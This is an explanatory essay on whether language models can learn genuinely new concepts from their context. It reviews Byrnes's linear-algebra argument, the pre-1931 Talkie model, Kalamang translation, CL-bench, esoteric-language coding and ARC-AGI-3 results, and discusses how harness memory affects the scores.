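The scores did push the model in the right direction, but seeing an attempt, even a bad one, also made the model more likely to repeat it. This resembles the imitator at the slot machine, which took its own pull as a good example to follow, though the causes may differ. These results show that improvement over repeated attempts doesn't prove that a model learns from reward. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models, or about feedback more informative than a score, such as an error message that can show a programmer what is wrong.

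### The linear-algebra thought experiment

All of this learning fits into a short context and uses ideas that the network already has. Byrnes often proposes a much harder test. Developers would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, then put linear-algebra textbooks in its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, even with the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

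His reason is that the concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. Each run of a transformer, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier parts of the text, but nothing travels from a higher layer to a lower one within a pass. If each new concept took five layers to work out, a model with 60 layers could build at most 12 on top of one another, however many textbooks it had. Concepts the model learned in training are easier, because its weights already let it recognise them. When a person studies for weeks, the connections in her brain change, so a page that made no sense at first becomes easy to read.

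One reader replied that models can get round this limit by writing. The last layer's result determines the next token, which the software feeds back into the first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 60,000 steps in sequence. It could write a short explanation of matrices that its early layers can use immediately, and build the next idea on that. Reinforcement learning could train models to write notes that they can use well and to notice when an explanation isn't working. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this and that the process might be messy and inefficient, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra was too.

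Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. The books in the context already explain matrices, but the model has to interpret those explanations from scratch on every forward pass, with the same weights. If a mathematician could send her notes back in time to before she had studied the subject, her younger self would still need weeks to understand them. Byrnes grants that a model could simulate any computer by following written rules, but says it wouldn't need to understand what that computer was doing.

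Another reader pointed out that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers. The first reader accepted this but thought models might manage anyway.

The limit on a single forward pass is a fact about transformers, but neither side has shown whether written notes can overcome it in practice. Byrnes's claim would follow if no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass, but he doesn't prove that, and it isn't obvious. A model can often expand a new concept into ones it already has. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the pair (1, 1) takes only simple arithmetic and gives (3, 3), which is three times the original pair, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model without the concept could work this way for a while, but its notes would get longer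 with every layer of theory, and the approach might become unworkable well before the end of the textbook.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, so his evidence was indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work say that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models have more trouble with unusual private code than with common software. These observations fit Byrnes's view, but they would also fit the milder view that models can learn new concepts from their context, though slowly and unreliably.

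A third reader suggested that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out models that complete eight-hour programming tasks, which involve learning how unfamiliar code works. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. If so, success on ordinary tasks is weak evidence against his theory. To test it, researchers need to know that the concepts a model uses were missing from its training data.

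## Can a model learn from its context what its training data never contained?

One way to ensure that a concept is absent from a model's training data is to train the model only on text older than the concept, as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford did in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Other researchers have tested current models on little-documented languages, invented laws and rarely used programming languages.

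### A model from 1930 learns some Python

Talkie has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents, court decisions and other text from before 1931, when digital computers didn't exist yet. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions into its context, then asked it to write others from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They gave the same test to a model with the same architecture that had trained on web pages, which include a lot of code, and to pairs of smaller models.

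Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt was enough. This is a generous rule. A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time will solve it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Levine and colleagues published the scores only as a chart whose scale ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models apparently solved no more than a quarter of the problems. The pre-1931 models did far worse but improved slowly and steadily with size.

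All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the two functions are

$$\text{encode}(x) = (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad \text{decode}(x) = (x - 5) \bmod 26$$

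where "mod 26" means starting again at the beginning of the alphabet after z. Talkie copied the first function and changed the plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a careless copier could also hit on that one-character change somewhere in 100 attempts. And people knew about ciphers long before 1931, so Talkie needed new notation for this problem, not a new idea.

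Some later text leaked into the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains, a 1925 book may have a preface from 1960. The researchers used software to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but Talkie's answers still include facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its training data could therefore also include a stray page about computers. But if enough text had leaked to teach it Python, it would probably have written more than one-line programs.

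The comparison with the twin has a different problem, which is text quality. Old books have to go through scanning software, which makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, the raw scanned text was only 30% as useful for training as a human transcription, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin had better text as well as more knowledge of code, so the gap between the two models doesn't show how much the missing knowledge mattered.

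Anyone can repeat the test, because the developers released Talkie's weights. The base model is the better choice, because modern Claude models helped train the chat version. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, points out that this training could have given the chat version knowledge from after 1930.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Linguists documented the Kalamang language only recently, and early tests suggested that a language model could learn to translate it from a 500-page grammar book in its context. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which parts of the book accounted for this result. They criticised the original test for using only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and for comparing the model with a person who could learn from the test itself.

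They separated the book's explanations from its example sentences with English translations, and gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the letters and words of a translation match those of a reference translation.

| In the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
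| Translated sentences | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The low scores in the first row are good evidence that the model knew almost no Kalamang beforehand. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book, and adding the explanations made no significant difference. A small translation model trained on the examples translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

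This looks like learning by analogy with examples rather than from stated rules. But the model could also use some grammatical information if it came in a convenient form. The word-by-word notes, which mark things like tense and the object of a verb, helped a lot with translation into Kalamang. When the model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, a standardised list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English helped it more than the whole book did. So much of its trouble was with extracting rules from a book written for linguists.

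Researchers can rule out prior knowledge more firmly by inventing a language. *The Gold Medals In An Empty Room* describes Camlang, which has a grammar book, a dictionary and a combination of features that no known language has. In 2025, GPT-5 answered 98% of a set of common-sense questions correctly in English but only 47% in Camlang, while people who had learned Camlang from the same materials scored 87%. People who checked the models' correct answers found that most came from matching individual words, although GPT-5 showed some grasp of the grammar.

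Even word matching depends on what a model already knows. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 existing invented languages. Some, like Interlingua, borrow their words from natural languages, so a phrase like "libere e equal" is easy to guess. Others, like Kotava, have entirely made-up words. The researchers searched the training text of one model, whose data can be downloaded, for phrases in each language. They found that more exposure went with better translation only for the borrowed vocabularies. Giving a small Qwen model dictionary entries raised its score by an average of 9.8 points for languages with made-up words and 5.1 for the others. Models evidently can use vocabulary from the context, and it helps most when they can't guess the words.

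### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

People get most of the new knowledge they need at work from documents such as manuals and regulations. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts of this kind, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some contexts describe the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language, some alter real facts or scientific definitions, and others use obscure or very recent material. To check that prior knowledge wasn't enough, the researchers tested a model without the contexts, and it solved less than 1% of the tasks.

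When given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. By May 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 27.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark scores. Several newer models have come out since.

These scores understate how well the models did, because an answer must meet every requirement of a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of tasks with that many requirements. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out a compulsory airspace request described in the manual and never filled in the drone's number or destination.

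*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of near miss is common. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 22.55% of the tasks. In about three-quarters of the tasks it failed by a single requirement, that requirement concerned a local rule, such as a prescribed label or an order of steps, rather than a fact. The best of twelve methods for finding relevant passages or checking answers improved the result by less than one percentage point.

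Yet when the researchers told the model to list the rules an answer must follow, its lists covered 94.4% of the relevant requirements. The pass rate rose to 28.14% when they had the model write this list first, then answer, check the answer against the list and fix it. Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using rules it could find. But finding a rule is easier than understanding a new concept, and the model still failed almost 72% of the tasks when it had its own list to work from.

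Results in the original study varied by type of task. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks based on legal and regulatory rules, but most solved less than 15% of those based on new mathematical systems. On average, the models solved 11.8% of the tasks that required them to work out a law from data or reason about a simulated environment. These tasks also had longer contexts, which could account for some of the difference.

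### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 ordinary programming problems that the best models could solve perfectly in Python and asked models to solve them in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. The prompt included the language's documentation.

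No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any language, even with five rounds of corrections. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, nearly all its programs broke the rules of the language, so it hadn't learned to write valid code from the documentation. The conference abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in the context mainly activate what a model learned in training.

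Three months later, the same group got a very different result with the same model. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models save files and run programs any number of times before submitting an answer. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly.

| Problems GPT-5.4 solved | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of corrections | Files and unlimited test runs |
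|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% with the new harness, but Kimi K2.5 scored 11.3%, although the two were within three points of each other on a standard test with familiar software.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it by hand. Opus, for example, failed one problem with a handwritten Brainfuck program, then solved it with a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long. When the researchers banned generating code this way, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. Both scores were still far above the 2 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved from the documentation alone, so being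 able to experiment helped a great deal even without Python-generated code.

Describing the trick in words barely helped weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when it also had a library of working helper code. It apparently understood the idea but could not write the helper code itself.

These languages are rare, but they aren't new. GitHub, the code-sharing site, has about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare projects. Still, Brainfuck has only eight commands, and 2,028 projects are plenty to learn them from. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the models' training data and don't claim that the languages were missing from it. Their result shows that a model can learn to work in a language it could barely use before, and that a test without tools can badly underestimate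 this ability.

### How to test a new system of concepts

None of these experiments refutes Byrnes's claim that a model can't learn a deep new subject, such as linear algebra, from textbooks in its context. Kalamang has nouns and verbs, fictional laws have courts and penalties, and a Brainfuck program uses the same loops as any other. The models had to attach new names and rules to ideas they already had, whereas Byrnes's claim is about new concepts that build on one another. The poor results on new mathematical systems fit his view, but careless mistakes with details could also explain them.

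A direct test could use a model like Talkie and a subject that began after its training data ends. Linear algebra is too old for this, but the theory of computation would do, since Alan Turing's founding paper appeared in 1936. Experts would write questions that the textbooks don't answer, and grade each one by how many layers of new concepts it needs. The researchers would then compare four versions of the model:

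- one with no textbooks
- one with the textbooks in its context and unlimited room for notes
- one whose weights had trained on the textbooks
- a twin whose pretraining had included the subject.

If Byrnes is right, the second version would do well on the shallow questions, but its scores would fall towards the first version's as the layers increased, while the twin's would stay high. If the second version did as well as the twin on the deepest questions, he would be wrong. If the twin failed them too, the questions would be too hard to test his view. The researchers should also give the second version an equally long textbook on a subject from before 1931, because *CL-bench* suggests that it might fail simply because it overlooked what it had read.

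Talkie is far too weak for this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which probably still couldn't work through a textbook on its own. Removing one subject from modern training data would allow a stronger model, but ideas from linear algebra or computing appear in so many documents that some would almost certainly remain. A new branch of mathematics would avoid this problem, if somebody could invent one with enough layers.

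## How well do models learn interactive environments they have never seen?

New games are easier to invent than new branches of mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, set up a game studio and built 135 games, which it released as a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. As with the three-button box, the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

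### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The benchmark is based on a definition of intelligence that François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, whereas Sutton defines it as the ability to achieve goals. By Chollet's definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by writing the strategy themselves. For example, a machine wired to press left and right on the box forever would collect many coins without learning anything.

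*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen, after considering data, time, computing power and risk. Thinking doesn't count as an action. This measure makes it possible to compare people with machines, and it penalises a player that tries everything blindly, but a high score doesn't mean that a model used little time or computing power.

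Chollet's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has all the evidence from the start, so the puzzles test how well a model draws conclusions but not how well it chooses what to try. The puzzles also became less novel over time, since developers could generate millions of similar ones for training. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers in a grid into the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

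### The games

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it changes only when the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player acting at random sometimes wins it, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

The designers relied only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectations that objects persist and collide, some shapes are symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The ARC games keep the general expectations about objects that most helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' study, but remove most of the specific knowledge that a model could have picked up from text.

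The designers also tried to make every game different from the others. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They rejected games in which a million random actions were enough to beat any level after the first.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. The last 55 are for a public contest, and ARC Prize guards them more closely. The scores below are from the semi-private games, except where they are labeled as contest scores. According to the technical paper, the hidden games are much harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, but according to ARC Prize's later testing policy, the public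 games are harder than the semi-private ones. So the hidden games are new to the models but may not be especially difficult.

The prompt for models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A model therefore knows slightly more than someone who finds the box, because it knows there is something to win, but it still has to discover what winning involves.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants got the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

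The launch announcement gave the human score as 100%, which means that every game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but these records don't support that.

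momom2, a critic who posts on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The objection is that ARC Prize kept any game that two people in ten could solve, and then calculated the human standard from the successful players alone. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. It matters less for comparing one model with another, because every model faces the same standard. Nor could it explain the gap in March 2026, when most models couldn't get through even the early levels that most people completed.

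### How the scoring works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a model that also needs 10 scores 100% on that level. A model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, here 50 actions, so the model that needs 100 would actually score 0%. A stopped model also can't reach the later levels.

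The squaring is meant to give blind search almost no credit. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, before this scoring was introduced, the winning program scored 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture and then tried those. According to the podcaster Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the program's author, its performance collapsed when the organisers began to score efficiency.

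Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score and the last is worth 6/21, so a model that completes all but the last level scores at most 15/21, or about 71%. The final score is the average over all the games.

Accounts of the human baseline disagree because ARC Prize changed it. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), after finding that one lucky choice early in a level could set a baseline that good players couldn't match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

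The median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels the baseline probably reflects better-than-average players.

### Results from March to December 2026

A model's score depends heavily on its harness, largely because the harness determines how much of the model's earlier reasoning remains available to it. In September, ARC Prize began reporting scores from two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider adapter uses the company's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

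| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | 0.1–0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
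| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figures are the ones ARC Prize published after it changed the scoring. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. In November, ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, already showed a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it didn't name the harness. That score is far above the model's standard one, so it probably came from a provider adapter. The same list shows a score of 99.09% for Carbon, another version of Gemini 4.

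The first large improvements came in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that preserved its reasoning between moves, which raised its score from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. So the earlier scores were low partly because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Alberto had written in July that models would solve the whole benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued, and with a provider adapter they did so in less than two months.

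Many smaller or cheaper models still do badly, including some that are very good at static puzzles. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests. Guiomar and colleagues found a similar gap between models' ability to draw conclusions and their ability to choose what to try. But long games also require more memory than a single puzzle, which could explain part of the difference.

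The contest is a separate check, because its entries run on the most closely guarded games. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. ARC Prize (2026) describes the group's leading entry at the end of June as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* puts the runner-up 1.40 percentage points behind, among 4,923 teams. These systems were built for this benchmark, so their scores are poor evidence of general ability, but leaked games are unlikely to explain them.

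### How the early models failed

At the start of May, when the best scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common problem was that the models observed something correctly but didn't fit it into a correct understanding of the whole game.

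The clearest example is the game cd82. The player controls a container of paint and has to reproduce a picture shown in the top-left corner by turning the container to the right angle and then dipping it. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth, that another key poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. At the three-button box, the equivalent mistake would be to notice that the left button lights the lamp and that the right button can release a coin, but not that lighting the lamp makes it possible to release the coin.

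GPT-5.5 had a different problem with cd82. It mistook the game for a falling-sand simulation or Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. Both models often mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules from the wrong game. In ls20, a game about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 suggested that the central object might be the ball from Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* says that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. But people do make mistakes of the same general kind, like the players who went straight to the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game.

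A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing, wrongly, that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be forgiving. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that it had to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Its score for the whole game was 2.04%. The first level is worth 1/28 of this seven-level game, so

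$$\left(\frac{h}{37}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{28} \approx 0.0204$$

which gives a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus had therefore been about three-quarters as efficient as the baseline player on that level, with a false theory of how the game worked. A good result on one easy level is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules.

In ar25, Opus recognized within four actions that movements were mirrored. On the second level, it discovered at action 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror, but it kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on what it had seen. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to commit too confidently to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 came up with more theories, including right ones, but couldn't settle on any. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is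 slightly weaker because the model didn't show its reasoning in the scored games, so ARC Prize had to rerun it in a way that encouraged it to explain itself.

These failures fit the critics' view fairly well. The models fell back on games that people had written about when they faced an environment nobody had described to them. But they also made correct observations that no text could have given them, such as which key rotated the container in cd82. They lacked a reliable way to turn such observations into a theory, test it, and drop it when it failed.

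### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra could do this in nearly every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* highlights the model's notes to itself, written in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In s5i5, a game with parts that change length, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the parts, and the changes are listed in order. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded where to click to turn something. In a different game, wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

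Notes like these contain pieces of a world model. For the three-button box, a note in the same style might be "lit: R → coin, dark", which is one entry in the table of rules. Earlier models also wrote notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser with information.

This is an interpretation of recorded games, so it is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' experiment on Othello-GPT's internal board. Astra's results make it hard to believe that some of the notes had no effect on its play, although this is possible in principle. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the notes were all it could carry from one turn to the next.

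ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the patrols would go. It then wrote a fourth program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is the kind of check that Sutton says language models lack, although Astra's weights didn't change. The human testers had no such tools, so these results aren't a fair comparison with people.

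With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A typical person who completes a level would beat the baseline about half the time. The strongest models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have worked it out, to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, because it thought AI would need much more exploration.

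The people had little reason to save actions, though. ARC Prize paid them for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so it made sense to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking first. Astra could reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 96% figure therefore shows that Astra needed less experience of the games, not that it needed less thought or money. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that its human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

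Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however, because Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". To average that much, a model has to play most levels about as efficiently as the human baseline. With the same setting in the standard harness, it scored 35.2%. So a language model can work out an environment that nobody has described to it, at least in small games with fixed rules, if it can keep track of what it has already learned.

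## Do high scores on new games show a general ability to learn?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September. Perhaps the models could already learn new games, but the test kept making them forget what they had learned. Perhaps developers had trained them on similar games. Or perhaps the models got better at learning new environments in general, in which case they should also have improved on tests that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3. More than one of these explanations could be true.

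### Memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of how memory affects the company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's standard harness software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the context could hold at most 42 pictures, and in a long game the model could no longer see its early moves.

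OpenAI turned on two settings it also uses in ChatGPT. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its 7.8% on the official leaderboard and with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Neither comparison is fair, because the 7.8% and 30.2% come from the semi-private games and the 38.3% does not. The settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, rather than increasing it fivefold as the leaderboard comparison suggests. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol plays better than Opus 5.

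ARC Prize later made a cleaner comparison. It ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in the standard harness and with OpenAI's memory settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The runs with memory also cost less at every level of effort, so extra thinking can't explain the higher scores. In the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

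Whether the settings count as outside help depends on what they add. According to The Decoder, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He acknowledged that different settings make companies' scores harder to compare, and asked that the settings and cost be reported clearly.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because the saved reasoning contains only what the model worked out for itself and so can't reveal how a game works. Erasing a person's plans after each move would also be a poor way to test how well she learns. These results therefore favour the view that the standard harness hid an ability the model already had. ARC Prize still reports standard scores, partly because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

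OpenAI's experiment also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's May study of failed games. In that study, GPT-5.5 kept producing theories without settling on one, but a model that has to work out the game again before every move might do that even if it reasons well.

Other harnesses have produced large gains. In March, Symbolica's *Achieving 36% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Agentica framework* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08% on the public games for Opus 4.6, which scored below 1% on the leaderboard. In Symbolica's system, one copy of the model directs others and receives only short summaries of what they find. However, Symbolica had worked with three of the public games before the launch. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a near-perfect score for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness, probably also on the public games. Both companies were promoting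 their own software.

Scores in the standard harness also rose, from at most 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, so memory can't explain the whole improvement. The newer models must be better at working out the games, writing useful notes, or both.

### Practice on similar games

Opus 5 came out four months after ARC Prize published the format of its games, which gave Anthropic time to train the model on similar games. ARC Prize tries to discount improvements that come from such training, but it can't see how a company trained its model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that Anthropic hasn't explained the model's improvement, and that there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual games.

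Developers are unlikely to have trained on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a far smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre.

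Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. He pointed out that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects developers to focus on the best-known interactive game benchmark first and cover more unusual cases later, as happened with coding tests.

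Kamradt is right that one game proves little. Opus 5's tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 on Witness is a stronger sign of practice, because Opus 5 was about ten points ahead of models of that class on ARC-AGI-3. If it had only become better at learning games, it should have led on both. The two results are therefore better explained by a modest general improvement and a larger one specific to games like ARC Prize's.

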